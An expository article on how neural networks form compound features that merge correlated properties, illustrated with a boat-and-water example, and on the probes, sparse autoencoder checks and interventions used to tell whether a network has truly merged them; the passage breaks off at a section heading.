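# Revising compound features in neural networks when the training data change

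## What a compound feature is and how training produces one

A compound feature is a single internal unit of a neural network that represents several properties of the input that could in principle occur separately. Training produces such a unit when distinguishing the properties would do little to improve the network's accuracy on the training data. For example, if nearly every photograph of a boat in an archive also shows water, a network can be right almost every time using one feature for "boat on water". This becomes a problem when later photographs show boats on land in boatyards or water at empty beaches, because the network then needs separate features for boats and water.

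Researchers in several fields ask whether further training or a direct change to the weights can take such a unit apart. Interpretability researchers study what trained networks represent internally. Continual learning researchers study training on data that change over time, and a newer group tries to delete or correct particular pieces of knowledge in language models. Most of the exact results come from very small networks whose features the experimenters chose. There is less evidence for large language models, and much of it is observational.

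In the running example of the boats, property A is "the picture shows a boat" and property B is "the picture shows water". A and B almost always occur together in the old data but occur independently in the new data.

### Features, directions and readouts

Each layer of a network uses trained weights to turn the numbers it receives into a new list of numbers, called the layer's activations. A feature is a property of the input that the network represents in those activations. Researchers usually assume that each feature has its own direction in activation space, and that the activation vector h is roughly the sum of these directions wᵢ, each multiplied by the strength fᵢ of its feature: h = f₁w₁ + f₂w₂ + … A feature's readout is the set of later weights that extract it from h and use it.

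*How Many Features Can a Language Model Store* (2026) proves that a feature's direction can be almost perpendicular to its readout vector, and that different features can have almost the same direction. Neither can happen if the feature vectors and readout vectors all have length close to 1. So two nearly parallel feature directions don't prove that there is a compound feature, because a long readout vector may amplify the small difference between them enough to tell the parts apart.

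A layer with m dimensions can hold at most m mutually perpendicular directions. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume et al., 2022) showed that small networks can store more features than that by letting the directions overlap, which is called superposition. The overlap causes interference, because the readout of one feature also picks up part of any other active feature whose direction overlaps with it. If features are sparse, meaning rarely active, they rarely interfere, and a ReLU (a function that replaces negative numbers with zero) can remove much of the interference that remains. Superposition differs from compounding, though the two are easy to confuse. Features in superposition still have their own directions, so a suitable readout can recover each one. The parts of a fully compound feature share a single direction, and the layer no longer contains the difference between them.

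Researchers look for features with a few standard tools. A probe is a small predictor trained to read a named property from the activations. A sparse autoencoder doesn't need a list of properties in advance. It rewrites each activation vector as a sum of a few directions, called latents, from a large learned dictionary, but it can merge properties that the network represents separately. A crosscoder is a sparse autoencoder trained on several models or checkpoints (saved stages of training) at once, so researchers can match features from before and after a change.

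A poor result from a linear probe does not show that a network has lost a feature, because a nonlinear readout may still recover it. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which two independent on-off features are stored in one dimension with opposite signs, h = f₁ − f₂. When the features are rare, a ReLU readout recovers both almost perfectly, since it fails only when both are on. A linear probe never explains more than half the variance of either feature, however rare they become.

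### Two properties in one dimension

The simplest network that forms a compound feature is a linear autoencoder, which learns to reproduce its input after passing it through a narrow hidden layer. Let A and B each have mean 0 and variance 1, with correlation r, and let the hidden layer hold a single number.

The data have variance 1 + r along the sum direction, (1,1)/√2, and 1 − r along the perpendicular difference direction, (1,−1)/√2. An autoencoder that minimises squared error keeps the direction with more variance, so for any positive r the hidden number is h = (A + B)/√2. The readout returns the average, (A + B)/2, as its estimate of both properties. Each estimate is off by half the difference between A and B, which gives a mean squared error of (1 − r)/2 per property and 1 − r in total.

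At r = 0.95 the total error is 0.05, out of a total variance of 2, so by any ordinary score this network has learned both properties. If the new data have r = 0 and the weights stay the same, the error rises twentyfold to 1, half of the total variance. A picture of a boat in a yard, with A one unit above its mean and B one unit below, produces h = 0, the same value as an average picture.

Retraining this network on the new data would not help. At r = 0 the variance is the same in every direction, so every one-dimensional code leaves an error of 1, and squared error does not push the weights away from (1,1)/√2. The error can fall to zero only if the network has a second hidden dimension. Even in the simplest case, then, new data in which the parts are uncorrelated are not enough to separate them, because the network also needs enough hidden dimensions to represent both.

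### What small nonlinear networks do with correlated features

In real networks, which have nonlinearities and many features sharing limited space, the outcome depends on more than r. Elhage and colleagues trained autoencoders with a ReLU on the output, using artificial features that were zero most of the time and otherwise took a random value between 0 and 1. They correlated the features in a set by making them switch on and off together, but drew each active feature's value independently.

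How the trained networks represented correlated features depended roughly on how much room they had. With enough room, the networks gave these features perpendicular directions, so they did not interfere. With less room, the networks placed them side by side, so their interference was positive. With too little room, the features collapsed into one. For a correlated pair a and b, the network kept (a + b)/√2 and dropped (a − b)/√2, as the linear autoencoder does. Features that never occurred together tended to get opposite directions.

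In one experiment with six features in three correlated pairs and a hidden layer of two dimensions, the collapse happened gradually. When the features were very sparse, their directions formed a hexagon with the partners in each pair next to each other. As the features became active more often, the partners' directions moved closer together, until the solution matched principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the directions of greatest variance. Compound features formed here only when the features were correlated, frequently active and short of dimensions. In a larger toy model, the features within each correlated set stayed nearly perpendicular to one another even though the model as a whole was in superposition. This gives some reason to expect fewer compound features in wide networks than the two-feature case suggests, though Elhage and colleagues were unsure how far their geometric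 results would carry over to real models.

Two features can also share a direction without being correlated. In a comment published with *Toy Models of Superposition*, Tom McGrath of DeepMind found the exact solution for two statistically independent features and one hidden dimension, leaving out the bias (the constant that a network can add to its output). When both features were important and often active, the best weights were about 1/√2 for each, so the features shared one direction. McGrath called this the "confused feature" regime, and Elhage and colleagues replied that they had not realised such a solution was possible without correlation.

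The missing bias probably explains a good part of it. For two independent features that are always active, with values spread evenly between 0 and 1, sharing the dimension leaves a total squared error of 1/12. Dedicating the dimension to one feature leaves 1/3, because the network must then output zero for the other. With a bias, the network can output the dropped feature's average instead, which reduces the dedicated code's error to 1/12. The two codes then tie, as they do in the linear case at r = 0.

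A shared direction is thus weak evidence that the old data tied two properties together, and removing the correlation does not necessarily remove the shared direction. McGrath also found settings in which the error has two separate minima, and the switch between the shared solution and the one with opposite directions appeared abrupt. If larger networks behave similarly, a gradual change in the data could leave the weights where they are for some time.

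### When interference helps

*From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry* (Prieto, Stevinson and colleagues, 2026) argues that interference, so far described as a drawback, is often useful when features are correlated. Its account comes closest to explaining why training on realistic data binds properties together.

The experimenters wanted both natural correlations and known features, so they used text from WikiText-103, a corpus of Wikipedia articles. They discarded stop-words such as prepositions and kept the 10,000 most frequent remaining words. They then merged every 20 consecutive lines or paragraphs into one sample and recorded only which words occurred in it. This gave about 1.6 million training samples, each a list of 10,000 zeros and ones. An autoencoder has to reproduce each list from a much smaller hidden layer. Each word counts as a feature, so the experimenters know which features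 the network should store.

In such a network the estimate for word i, before the ReLU, has three terms:

‖wᵢ‖² fᵢ + Σ ⟨wᵢ, wⱼ⟩ fⱼ + bᵢ

The first term is the word's own signal, the sum over all the other words is the interference, and the last term is the bias. If words occurred independently, the interference would be noise, and the best solution would keep the overlaps ⟨wᵢ, wⱼ⟩ small, give each direction a length near 1, and use a negative bias and the ReLU to remove the remaining interference. But when word j tends to occur with word i, its contribution to the sum is evidence that word i is present. Prieto and colleagues call this constructive interference. When the data vary along no more directions than the hidden layer has dimensions, a linear autoencoder reconstructs the data perfectly, and the interference on each feature is proportional to the feature itself.

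The boat network fits this description. Its estimate of A is ½A + ½B, where the ½B is interference. In the old data B is nearly equal to A, so ½B is almost as good as another ½A.

A tight bottleneck and weight decay both push networks towards such solutions. A bottleneck is tight when the hidden layer is much smaller than the number of features. Weight decay is a common penalty on the sum of squared weights. Filtering out interference takes a direction of about unit length for every feature, so this sum grows with the number of features. If the network instead projects onto a few shared directions, the sum equals the number of hidden dimensions, which is smaller. Prieto and colleagues first tested the effect of width using 12 artificial features whose correlations formed a ring. The ReLU autoencoder reproduced the ring when it had fewer than six hidden dimensions, switched to opposite pairs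 between six and ten, and gave every feature its own direction at twelve. On the Wikipedia data, words clustered by meaning at 200 hidden dimensions. The clusters weakened at 800 but came back at that width when the experimenters added weight decay.

The months of the year are the best-known example. In the corpus, January occurs more often with December and February than with August, and the other months likewise occur more often with their neighbours. PCA on the twelve month entries of the zero-and-one lists therefore places the months on a circle, and the weights of a trained ReLU autoencoder with 1,000 hidden dimensions show the same circle. The months' directions overlap, with no two perpendicular, but a linear readout still recovered the individual months with an R² of 0.98 (1 would be perfect).

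"Christmas" is closer to a compound feature. Given that word alone, the autoencoder reconstructed it at about 0.2, where the correct value is 1. It relied on words like "December" to supply the rest, and other words improved the reconstruction in 81% of the validation samples containing "Christmas". For "Beatles" and the band members' surnames, reconstruction from the word alone was almost useless, but R² was above 0.5 in natural contexts, where related words could help.

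Prieto and colleagues remark in a footnote that the network learns its overlaps from the correlations in the training sample, so interference will align less well with the signal on test data whose correlations differ. In the boat network, for example, the borrowed ½B carries no information about A at r = 0, and it adds an error of 0.25 to the 0.25 that comes from carrying only half of A's signal. The paper comes closest to an experiment on this in its single-word tests on "Christmas" and "Beatles", and the results are consistent with the footnote.

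The main patterns also appeared on a second corpus, OpenWebText, and in a two-layer transformer (the architecture of current language models) trained to list the words it had seen so far. One limitation is that the autoencoders use the same weights for storing and reading, which language models mostly do not. Another is that similar shapes can form without correlations in the inputs, because the computation uses them. For example, networks trained to add numbers modulo 113 form circles, and a network trained to compare the positions of American cities forms a map. Training on a new dataset with different correlations but the same task should change these structures little.

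### Concepts as modes of the data

Everything above concerns trained networks. In *A mathematical theory of semantic development in deep neural networks*, Saxe, McClelland and Ganguli (2018) worked out the order in which bundles of properties form during training and when they split.

Their network receives the identity of an item and learns to output its properties. It has two layers of weights and no nonlinearity, so its learning can be solved exactly. Their example has four items, a canary, a salmon, an oak and a rose. Both animals can move, and each item also has one property of its own: flying, swimming, bark or petals. Singular value decomposition breaks the table of associations between items and properties into modes. Each mode pairs a pattern across items with a pattern across properties, and has a strength s, its singular value, which reflects how much of the table it accounts for.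 After a uniform mode that all the items share, the strongest mode separates animals from plants. Weaker modes separate bird from fish and flower from tree.

On this account, a concept such as "animal" is a set of properties that vary together across items. A compound feature is a mode that finer modes have not yet split into parts.

The network learns each mode along an S-shaped curve, with a long wait followed by a fast rise. This takes about (τ/s) ln(s/ε), where s is the mode's singular value, τ depends on the learning rate, and ε is the small starting value. The learning time is therefore roughly proportional to 1/s, so the network learns broad distinctions first because they have larger singular values. The modes are spread out in time because the network is deep; a network with a single layer of weights learns all its modes at nearly the same time.

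The same scaling applies to the boats. The sum of A and B has strength 1 + r and the difference has strength 1 − r, which are 1.95 and 0.05 at r = 0.95. A deep linear autoencoder with two hidden dimensions can represent both, but starting from small weights it would take about 39 times as long to learn the difference as to learn the sum. Stopping training early therefore leaves a compound feature even when the network has enough dimensions to represent A and B separately.

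Some compound features split into their parts even when the data do not change. Partway through training, the network's estimate that a salmon can fly rises, because it has learned that salmon are animals but has not yet learned to tell fish from birds. The estimate falls again once the network learns the finer mode that separates the two. That distinction was in the training data all along, but it was weak. Saxe and colleagues compare the temporary error with children saying that worms have bones.

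Distinctions can also be too weak to learn at all. For categories hidden in noisy data, Saxe and colleagues derive a quantity they call category coherence:

C = [(p − q)² / q(1 − q)] × KₒK_f / √(NₒN_f)

Here Kₒ of the Nₒ items share K_f of the N_f features. A shared feature appears in a member of the category with probability p, and the background rate is q. If C is 1 or less, the network does not learn the category. The threshold is fairly easy to meet. When the first factor equals 1, the network can learn a group of 40 items with 40 common features among 1,000 items and 1,600 features. Still, a handful of boats on dry land among thousands on water might well fall below a threshold of this kind. The network would then go on treating boat and water as one thing, even though the data contained exceptions.

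### The same statistics in language models

Saxe's theory covers linear networks, and Prieto's experiments use small networks. Two studies from 2026 connect the statistics of text to the geometry of full-sized language models.

In *Hierarchical Concept Geometry in Language Models Emerges from Word Co-occurrence*, Nava and Wyart (2026) observe that words close together in a taxonomy, such as "bird" and "animal", appear near each other in text more often than words far apart in it. They prove that if co-occurrence falls off with distance in the taxonomy, the strongest mode of the co-occurrence table tracks only depth in the tree, the next strongest modes separate broad branches, and weaker ones separate finer branches. They found this pattern in word2vec, an older method that derives a vector for each word from co-occurrence alone, and in the output word vectors of Gemma 2B, a language model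 from Google. This is the broad-to-fine arrangement that Saxe and colleagues describe. The Gemma result concerns the strength of the modes in a finished model, and does not show that Gemma learned them in that order.

The other study bears more directly on revision. In *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations*, Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues (2026) derived the circle of months from the way month names co-occur, and compared the prediction with word vectors and the internal representations of a large language model. To try to break the circle, they deleted every entry linking one month to another from a co-occurrence table for 25,000 words of English Wikipedia, then computed new 1,000-dimensional word vectors. The months still formed a circle in the right order.

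This happens because many other words carry information about the season. "Ski" occurs more often with "December" than with "August", while "beach" occurs more often with "August". A handful of strongly seasonal words was enough to restore the order of the months, but the number words from "one" to "seventeen" were not. Karkada and colleagues also give a mathematical explanation. The strength of the seasonal modes grows with the number of seasonal words, and the deletion affects only 12 × 12 entries of a very large table.

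This suggests that compound features may be hard to revise. New data may break the direct link between boats and water but leave many indirect ones intact, through harbours, sails, gulls and fishing nets. If those still vary together, the mode that binds A to B may barely weaken. However, the deletion experiment used word vectors, and neither study isolated a pair of properties in a large language model and showed that they share one direction because they are correlated. The two studies do establish that the statistics that produce compound features in small networks also shape the geometry of large ones.

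### Four things "revised" can mean

People who say that a network has revised a compound feature may have quite different changes in mind.

Separation is the most demanding, because the network must gain a direction for the difference between A and B, and later layers must use the two properties independently. Being able to read both properties from the activations is not enough to show this, since a network could carry boat and water on separate directions and still base every decision on their sum. Shi and colleagues grade claims about features on six levels, and put "a decoder can recover it" well below "intervening on it changes behaviour through the claimed pathway".

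A second kind of change leaves the compound feature intact but changes what it is associated with. Suppose "boat on water" used to trigger the caption "harbour" and now triggers "regatta". The association has changed, but the network is no better at telling a boat from water.

Someone may instead want to remove one part (B) and keep the other (A), so that boats can still be recovered from the layer but water cannot. If the unit is fully compound, erasing the shared direction removes both, so the network must represent A separately before B can be removed.

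The mildest intervention cuts or overrides the readout, so the network stops producing outputs about water but its activations stay the same.

The figures below show the differences for the boat network on the new data, with r = 0. Separation uses two hidden dimensions, and every other row uses one.

| Revision | What the hidden layer carries | Total squared error for A and B | Share of B's variance a linear probe recovers |
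|---|---|---|---|
| None | (A + B)/√2 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Separating A and B | A and B, on separate directions | 0 | 1 |
| Tying the unit to a new output | (A + B)/√2 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Removing B | A | 1 | 0 |
| Silencing the output for B | (A + B)/√2 | 1.5 | 0.5 |

Removing B gives the same error score as doing nothing, because a perfect estimate of A exactly offsets the loss of B. Silencing the output for B also leaves the probe's result unchanged. The gap between output and activations is wider still on the old data, where a linear probe would recover 97.5% of B's variance from the activations even with the output for B silenced.

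## Finding out whether the network has tied the properties together

Before trying to revise a compound feature, researchers need evidence that the network has one. They start with inputs that have only one of the properties, because on the old data a network with one shared feature gives almost the same answers as a network with two separate ones. They then test what a layer's activations contain, and change the activations to find out what later layers use.

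### Inputs that pull the properties apart

The experimenter needs four groups of pictures in roughly equal numbers: boats without water, water without boats, boats with water, and neither. The old data contain few pictures of boats on land or of empty water, so someone usually has to collect or stage these.

Suppose boats and water each appear in half of the old pictures, with a correlation of 0.95, and a layer holds only the sum of the two properties. A probe for boats is right whenever the sum is 0 or 2, and is at chance when the sum is 1. It scores 98.75% on the old data. It scores 75% when all four combinations of boats and water are equally common, and 50% when it has to tell boats on land from water without boats.

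*Probing the Probes* (2025) compared ordinary concept probes with probes deliberately trained on features that correlate with a concept but are not necessary for it. The ordinary probes often reached high accuracy while relying heavily on such features.

### Probing for each part

Using the four groups, the experimenter trains one probe for boats and one for water, and scores each probe on both labels. If the layer represents the properties separately, each probe should score near 100% on its own label and 50% on the other. If the layer holds only the sum, all four scores are 75%.

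*From Isolation to Entanglement* (2025) used a larger grid of this kind on the middle layers of two language models, Pythia-70M and Gemma-2-2B. Its yes-or-no probes were almost perfectly accurate on their own concepts and at chance on all the others. That is the pattern to hope for after a successful separation.

A bad grid is harder to interpret because a linear probe can fail on features that a nonlinear readout recovers, as the example h = f₁ − f₂ showed. The experimenter should therefore also train a small nonlinear probe to tell boats on land from empty water. But more powerful probes can succeed just by memorising their training examples. *Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss* (2026) describes a standard check for language models, the control task, which assigns random labels to words. A probe that does about as well on random labels as on real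 ones has probably memorised the words.

An untrained network is another useful control. Shi and colleagues cite a study of chess models in which probes scored 0.89 on castling rights even when the model's weights were random, because the move number and the format of the game record revealed much of the answer.

### Comparing the directions

The four groups also give an estimate of each feature direction. The estimate for boat is the average activation for "boat alone" minus the average for "neither", and the estimate for water is the average for "water alone" minus the average for "neither". Comparing these estimates is better than comparing the probes' weight vectors, which are readouts and can differ greatly from the feature directions.

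In a fully compound layer, the two directions are parallel, and "boat alone" and "water alone" produce the same average activation if the parts have equal weight. Nearly parallel directions suggest a compound feature but don't prove there is one, because a long enough readout may still separate them. Perpendicular directions are good evidence against a fully compound feature if the differences are larger than the noise in the averages.

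A third possibility is that the layer responds to the combination itself, perhaps with an extra feature for "boat on water" alongside separate features for the parts. The groups can also be used to test for this. If the layer only adds a boat direction and a water direction, the average for "both" equals "boat alone" plus "water alone" minus "neither". A large deviation from this suggests that the layer responds to the combination. Removing the extra feature would be much easier than splitting a shared one.

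Researchers should make these comparisons before any step that changes the angles. *How Do Linear Probes Emerge?* (2026) reports a largest cosine of 0.069 between its concept directions and treats this as a property of the model. But the figure was calculated after Gram–Schmidt orthogonalisation, which subtracts from each direction its overlap with the earlier ones, so it is weak evidence about the angles in the model.

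### Changing the activations

Probes and directions show what a layer contains, but not whether later layers use it. *How Do Linear Probes Emerge?* traced which internal components of two models contributed to a concept probe and which contributed to the output. Removing the components that contributed only to the probe made the probe's score collapse, but changed the output in at most 25% of cases. Removing those that contributed only to the output changed the output every time and hardly affected the probe.

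In the boat example, the experimenter removes the suspected shared direction and tests the network on questions about boats and about water. If only the answers about boats change, the network does not rely on this direction for both. If both change, the cause could be a compound feature, two overlapping directions, or an intervention strong enough to damage the whole network. To help rule out general damage, the experimenter can also remove random directions, making a change of the same size.

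The most convincing evidence against a compound feature is a double dissociation, a term from neuroscience. One intervention impairs answers about boats but not about water, and another does the reverse. Failing to find such a pair of interventions is weaker evidence for a compound feature, because the search may have missed it.

Sometimes the readout ties the properties together even though the layer represents them separately. Shi and colleagues describe an experiment called SHIFT, in which a linear classifier learned to predict people's professions from a language model's activations, using training data in which gender predicted profession perfectly. On balanced data, accuracy in the worst-performing group was 24.4% with Pythia-70M and 18.2% with Gemma-2-2B.

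A person then read descriptions of the sparse autoencoder latents that influenced the classifier and switched off the ones that seemed irrelevant to profession. This raised worst-group accuracy to 76.0% and 50.0%, while switching off the same number of random latents did not help. The language models had evidently kept gender and profession at least partly separate, so the fault lay mostly in the classifier, and tests of the outputs alone would not have shown this.

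An intervention on a latent can also fail because the latent is inactive. Switching it off then changes nothing, however important the feature is. In a toy experiment reported by Shi and colleagues, 22 latents pointed almost exactly along known features, but two of them stayed inactive whenever their feature was present. In a badly trained dictionary, as many as 17 did.

### When the measuring tool makes the bundle

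Researchers often first suspect a compound feature because the inputs that most strongly activate a unit all share a combination of properties, such as boats on water. This is poor evidence by itself. Shi and colleagues cite a study of BERT, an older language model, in which people found patterns in 80% of the sets of sentences that most activated single coordinates, 82% of the sets that most activated random directions, and only 14% of random sets of sentences.

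Sparse autoencoders can produce more systematic false alarms. Each latent has an encoder vector, which determines when it is active, and a decoder vector, which it adds to the reconstruction. Training rewards accurate reconstruction and keeps L0, the average number of latents active at once, low. Neither objective directly rewards finding the features the network uses.

The most harmless result is splitting, where several latents share one feature. In *A is for Absorption*, Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024) found a dictionary for Gemma-2-2B with separate latents for words starting with a lower-case "l" and a capital "L". Splitting does not necessarily reflect finer structure in the network. Shi and colleagues cite a case with only two true features, where a random dictionary of 1,000 latents scored better on the training objective than the best dictionary of two latents.

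#### Absorption

Absorption can make separate features look like a compound one. Chanin and colleagues demonstrated absorption with four artificial features whose directions were perpendicular to each other in a 50-dimensional space. Feature 0 was active 25% of the time and the other three 5% each. When all four were independent, a sparse autoencoder with four latents recovered them perfectly.

The experimenters then let feature 1 occur only when feature 0 was also active, and kept its overall rate at 5%. The autoencoder learned one latent that was active when feature 0 occurred without feature 1, and another that was active for feature 1 and added both features' directions to the reconstruction. The reconstruction was still perfect, and the average number of latents needed for the two features fell from 0.30 to 0.25, because only one latent was needed when both were present.

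If an archive has many pictures of empty sea but none of boats on land, a dictionary may learn a "boat plus water" latent even though the layer stores the two features in perpendicular directions. Comparing the latent's encoder and decoder vectors reveals this, because the decoder contains both features but the encoder responds only to boats.

Chanin and colleagues found the same thing in Gemma-2-2B. One latent seemed to stand for "starts with S", but it was inactive on the word "short", which the model could spell. A latent for the word "short" was active instead. Its decoder had a cosine of only 0.12 with the "starts with S" probe direction, but the latent was so strongly active that it contributed about as much of that direction as the main latent normally did.

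Switching off the "short" latent sharply reduced the model's preference for the correct letter. After the experimenters removed the probe direction from the latent, switching the latent off had no significant effect. The model was therefore using the "starts with S" part, which the dictionary had included in the "short" latent.

Chanin and colleagues found absorption in every language-model dictionary they tested, including some for Llama 3.2 1B and Qwen2 0.5B. Their measure probably underestimates absorption, because it only counts cases where the main latent is completely inactive and a single other latent dominates. It also relies on hand-picked thresholds and a single spelling task.

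#### Dictionaries that are too narrow

A dictionary with too few latents merges features for a different reason. Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso (2025) studied this case in *Feature Hedging*, using one latent and two perpendicular features. When the features were independent, the latent represented only the more frequent one. When the second feature occurred only alongside the first, the latent also included the second at about a quarter of the first's strength. When the features tended not to occur together, the latent included a negative amount of the second.

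The one-dimensional boat network had the same problem, but here the bottleneck is in the measuring tool. A stronger sparsity penalty removed the mixing when the features had a weak positive correlation, but not when one feature implied the other or when the correlation was negative.

To measure hedging in language models, Chanin and colleagues added 64 latents to a trained dictionary and continued training. If the old latents had contained parts of the newly covered features, their decoders should shift more along the new latents' directions than along random ones. The effect was strongest in dictionaries with 4,096 latents or fewer, but still present at 65,536, the largest size tested.

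Widening the dictionary only partly solves the problem, because absorption tends to get worse with width. Hedging is also harder to spot than absorption. It affects both the encoder and the decoder, so a hedged latent looks just like one that accurately represents a compound feature.

#### The wrong sparsity setting

A dictionary with enough latents can still merge features if its L0, the average number of latents active at once, is wrong. *Sparse but Wrong* (Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, 2026) used a toy model with five features, each active 40% of the time, so on average two were active at once. One feature was positively correlated with the other four. A dictionary with an L0 of 2 recovered all five features. When the L0 was 1.8, the latents for those four each also included some of the feature correlated with them, even though training had started from the correct solution.

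A larger toy model had 50 correlated features, with 11 active on average. At an L0 of 5, every latent in the trained dictionary was a mixture of features, yet its reconstruction error was 2.73, against 4.88 for a dictionary of the correct features at the same L0. Choosing the dictionary with the lower reconstruction error would therefore have meant choosing the wrong one. At an L0 of 18, many latents were correct, though others were not.

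Lowering L0 gradually from 20 to the correct value of 11 during training fully repaired the sparse autoencoder's dictionary, but raising it gradually from 2 to 11 did not. A sparse autoencoder is itself a small neural network, so this is a modest example of mixed features persisting after the constraint that produced them was relaxed.

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso suggest checking how similar the decoder vectors are, because mixing features makes the vectors overlap. In the toy model, the similarity was lowest at the correct L0. In dictionaries for Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.2-1B, it rose sharply once L0 fell below about 200, which was roughly where sparse probes worked best. Many published dictionaries have an L0 below 100. The check is better at ruling out L0 values that are far too low than at finding the best one, because the similarity can stay near its minimum over a very wide range.

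These results suggest a simple test for a suspicious latent. The test runs the network, with its weights unchanged, on the four balanced groups and trains a new, wider dictionary with a higher L0 on those activations. Because the weights are the same, a compound feature in the network should still appear in the new dictionary. A bundle that came from correlations in the original dictionary's training data should weaken or disappear.

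### When the merged latent is right

Researchers can also make the opposite mistake and treat an accurate result as a fault in the dictionary. Shi and colleagues point out that a dictionary may not match a list of the true properties in the data because the network itself has merged some of them. In the one-dimensional boat network, for instance, a single latent for "boat on water" is the correct description.

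This possibility is worth taking seriously because small networks merge correlated features when they are short of dimensions. As with the ring of artificial features, ReLU autoencoders with two or three hidden dimensions had much the same pattern of overlaps as linear ones when Prieto and colleagues used correlations that followed a figure of eight or a sphere.

The supervised probe that distinguishes boats on land from empty water is the best way to tell the two mistakes apart, because it does not depend on a dictionary. If it succeeds on new examples, the layer encodes the difference and the merged latent is at best incomplete. If linear and nonlinear probes both fail even with plenty of data, the network probably does merge the properties at that layer.

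That conclusion may not hold elsewhere in the network. In Gemma-2-2B, Chanin and colleagues could not measure absorption beyond layer 17, because by then attention had moved the spelling information from the word to the end of the prompt. Experimenters who probed only the word's position could easily conclude that the model had lost the information. They therefore need to check several layers and, in language models, several positions in the text.

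### Whole patterns of activity as units

Compound features may also involve patterns across many neurons. Wu, Alaniz and colleagues (2025), in *Concept-Guided Interpretability via Neural Chunking*, borrow the idea of a chunk from psychology, where it means a group of items that people perceive or remember as a whole. In a network, they define a chunk as a region of activity that a set of neurons C keeps returning to. An activation h belongs to the chunk if

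‖h_C − h̄_C‖² / d ≤ Δ

where h_C is the activity of those neurons, h̄_C is its average, d is the number of neurons in the layer, and Δ is the allowed deviation.

They find chunks in three ways:

- Discrete sequence chunking suits small networks. It sorts each neuron's activity into a few levels, writes each state of the network as a string, and repeatedly merges strings that often occur next to each other.
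- Population averaging needs labels. It averages the activity over all occurrences of a concept and keeps the neurons that stay close to their average every time.
- Unsupervised chunk discovery needs no labels. It learns a dictionary of typical activity patterns, so that each activation closely matches one of them.

In a small recurrent network trained on letter sequences such as ABCD, replacing the hidden state with one from another point in the sequence reliably changed the next predicted letter. In LLaMA-3-8B, Wu and colleagues found distinct chunks for "cheese", "cake" and "cheesecake". Setting the relevant neurons to a word's chunk pushed the generated text towards that topic, and setting them to zero could make the model avoid the word. The chunks also detected the words better than individual latents from a sparse autoencoder did.

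These interventions show that the patterns affect the output. They are much weaker evidence that the network uses each pattern as an indivisible unit, because copying a whole pattern also copies any separate features inside it. A stricter test would be to copy only some of the neurons or directions and check whether the output reflects part of the concept without the rest.

Population averaging also needs the four groups of inputs. If every boat in the sample is on water, neurons that respond only to water will have steady activity across the boat pictures, and the method will include them in the "boat" chunk.

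Wu and colleagues trained a recurrent network on sequences in which the letters CD meant different things in "CDAB" and "ABCD". Its activity contained more kinds of chunk after training than before. Training can evidently create new states that distinguish contexts, though this network started from scratch and so had no old chunk to take apart.

### Shared neurons and separate subspaces

Two properties can be separable even when the same neurons respond to both. In *Constructing Interpretable Features from Compositional Neuron Groups*, Shafran, Geiger and Geva (2025) broke down the activity of neurons in GPT-2, Gemma 2 and Llama 3.1 into groups that are active together. Related features, such as those for the days of the week, shared a core set of neurons, but each day's feature also had its own neurons that promoted or suppressed that day.

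Features can be separable even when they have no neurons of their own. In *Neural networks are more modular than single neurons suggest*, Saha, Bergen and Khosla (2026) looked for separate subspaces, or sets of directions, in a layer's activations. They transformed the activations with a matrix Q so that one block of the result served function A, another served function B, and a third held everything else. Q could be a permutation, which only sorts neurons into groups, an orthogonal matrix, which rotates the space, or a general invertible matrix, which can also separate directions that are not perpendicular.

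The clearest results come from recurrent networks trained on 11 cognitive tasks. Saha and colleagues picked two tasks with no computation in common, removed each subspace in turn, and measured how selectively each removal impaired one of the two tasks.

| Network type | Individual neurons | Orthogonal subspaces | General linear subspaces |
|---|---|---|---|
| Softplus | 0.59 | 0.73 | 0.70 |
| Tanh | 0.00 | 0.37 | 0.47 |

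In the network whose neurons apply the nonlinear function tanh, removing individual neurons gave no sign that the tasks were separable, and a search for better groups of neurons reached only 0.08. But removing subspaces from the same network produced a clear double dissociation.

In a Swin image model, grouping neurons barely separated an image's content from its artistic style, while a general linear map separated them well. In language models, orthogonal and general linear maps also separated syntax from meaning much better than groups of neurons did.

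Saha and colleagues tested the vision and language models by checking which images or sentences lay closest together in each subspace. They did not remove the subspaces and measure the effect on behaviour, so they showed a causal double dissociation only in the recurrent networks.

These results are a reason to try subspaces before concluding that boats and water are inseparable. If a linear map separates them, the layer does not have a fully compound feature. But no map can recover a difference that the layer has lost, and in the one-dimensional boat network an invertible linear map can only rescale the layer's single number. Saha and colleagues also did not choose their pairs for strong correlation in the training data, so success rates may be lower for properties that almost always occur together.

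### Deciding between the explanations

| Observation | Rival explanations | Deciding test |
|---|---|---|
| A boat probe works well on the old data | The layer represents boats, or the probe reads water instead | Score the probe on boats on land and empty water |
| Boat and water probes do equally well on both labels | The layer holds only a shared feature, or a linear probe is too weak | Train a nonlinear probe on boats on land against empty water, with random labels as a control |
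| One latent covers both properties | The network merges them, or the dictionary does so through absorption, hedging or a low L0 | Probe for the difference, compare encoder with decoder, and retrain a wider dictionary on balanced inputs with a higher L0 |
| A latent is silent on inputs that have its property | Another latent has absorbed the property, or the layer does not represent it there | Switch off the other active latents, with and without their component along the probe direction |
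| Removing one direction changes answers about both | The network uses a shared feature, the directions overlap, or the intervention causes general damage | Look for a double dissociation, and remove random directions as a control |
| Probes separate the parts but the output treats them as one | The readout combines them, or later layers ignore the difference | Change one part at a time and measure the output |
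| Copying a chunk brings out a whole concept | The chunk is a single unit, or it contains several separate features | Copy parts of the chunk separately |
| The same neurons respond to both properties | The feature is compound, or separate directions run through shared neurons | Remove subspaces found with a rotation or a general linear map |

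## Judging how firmly a compound feature is fixed

A compound feature that passes these tests may still be easy or hard to revise. Research on how features develop during training suggests four properties that could matter:

- Age is the amount of training since the feature first appeared. Researchers estimate it by matching features across saved checkpoints or, in toy models, by counting from the first example that contained the feature.
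- Strength is the length of the feature direction, ‖wᵢ‖. A strong feature changes the activations a lot when it is active.
- Breadth of use is the share of inputs on which the feature is active, or how evenly its activity spreads over them.
- The last property is the number of later features built on it. Researchers estimate this by counting the narrower features that are active mostly where the broad one is. They can also remove the feature and see how much the network's predictions suffer.

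All four are indirect, because the only direct measure of resistance is what happens when the data change.

### Which features last through training

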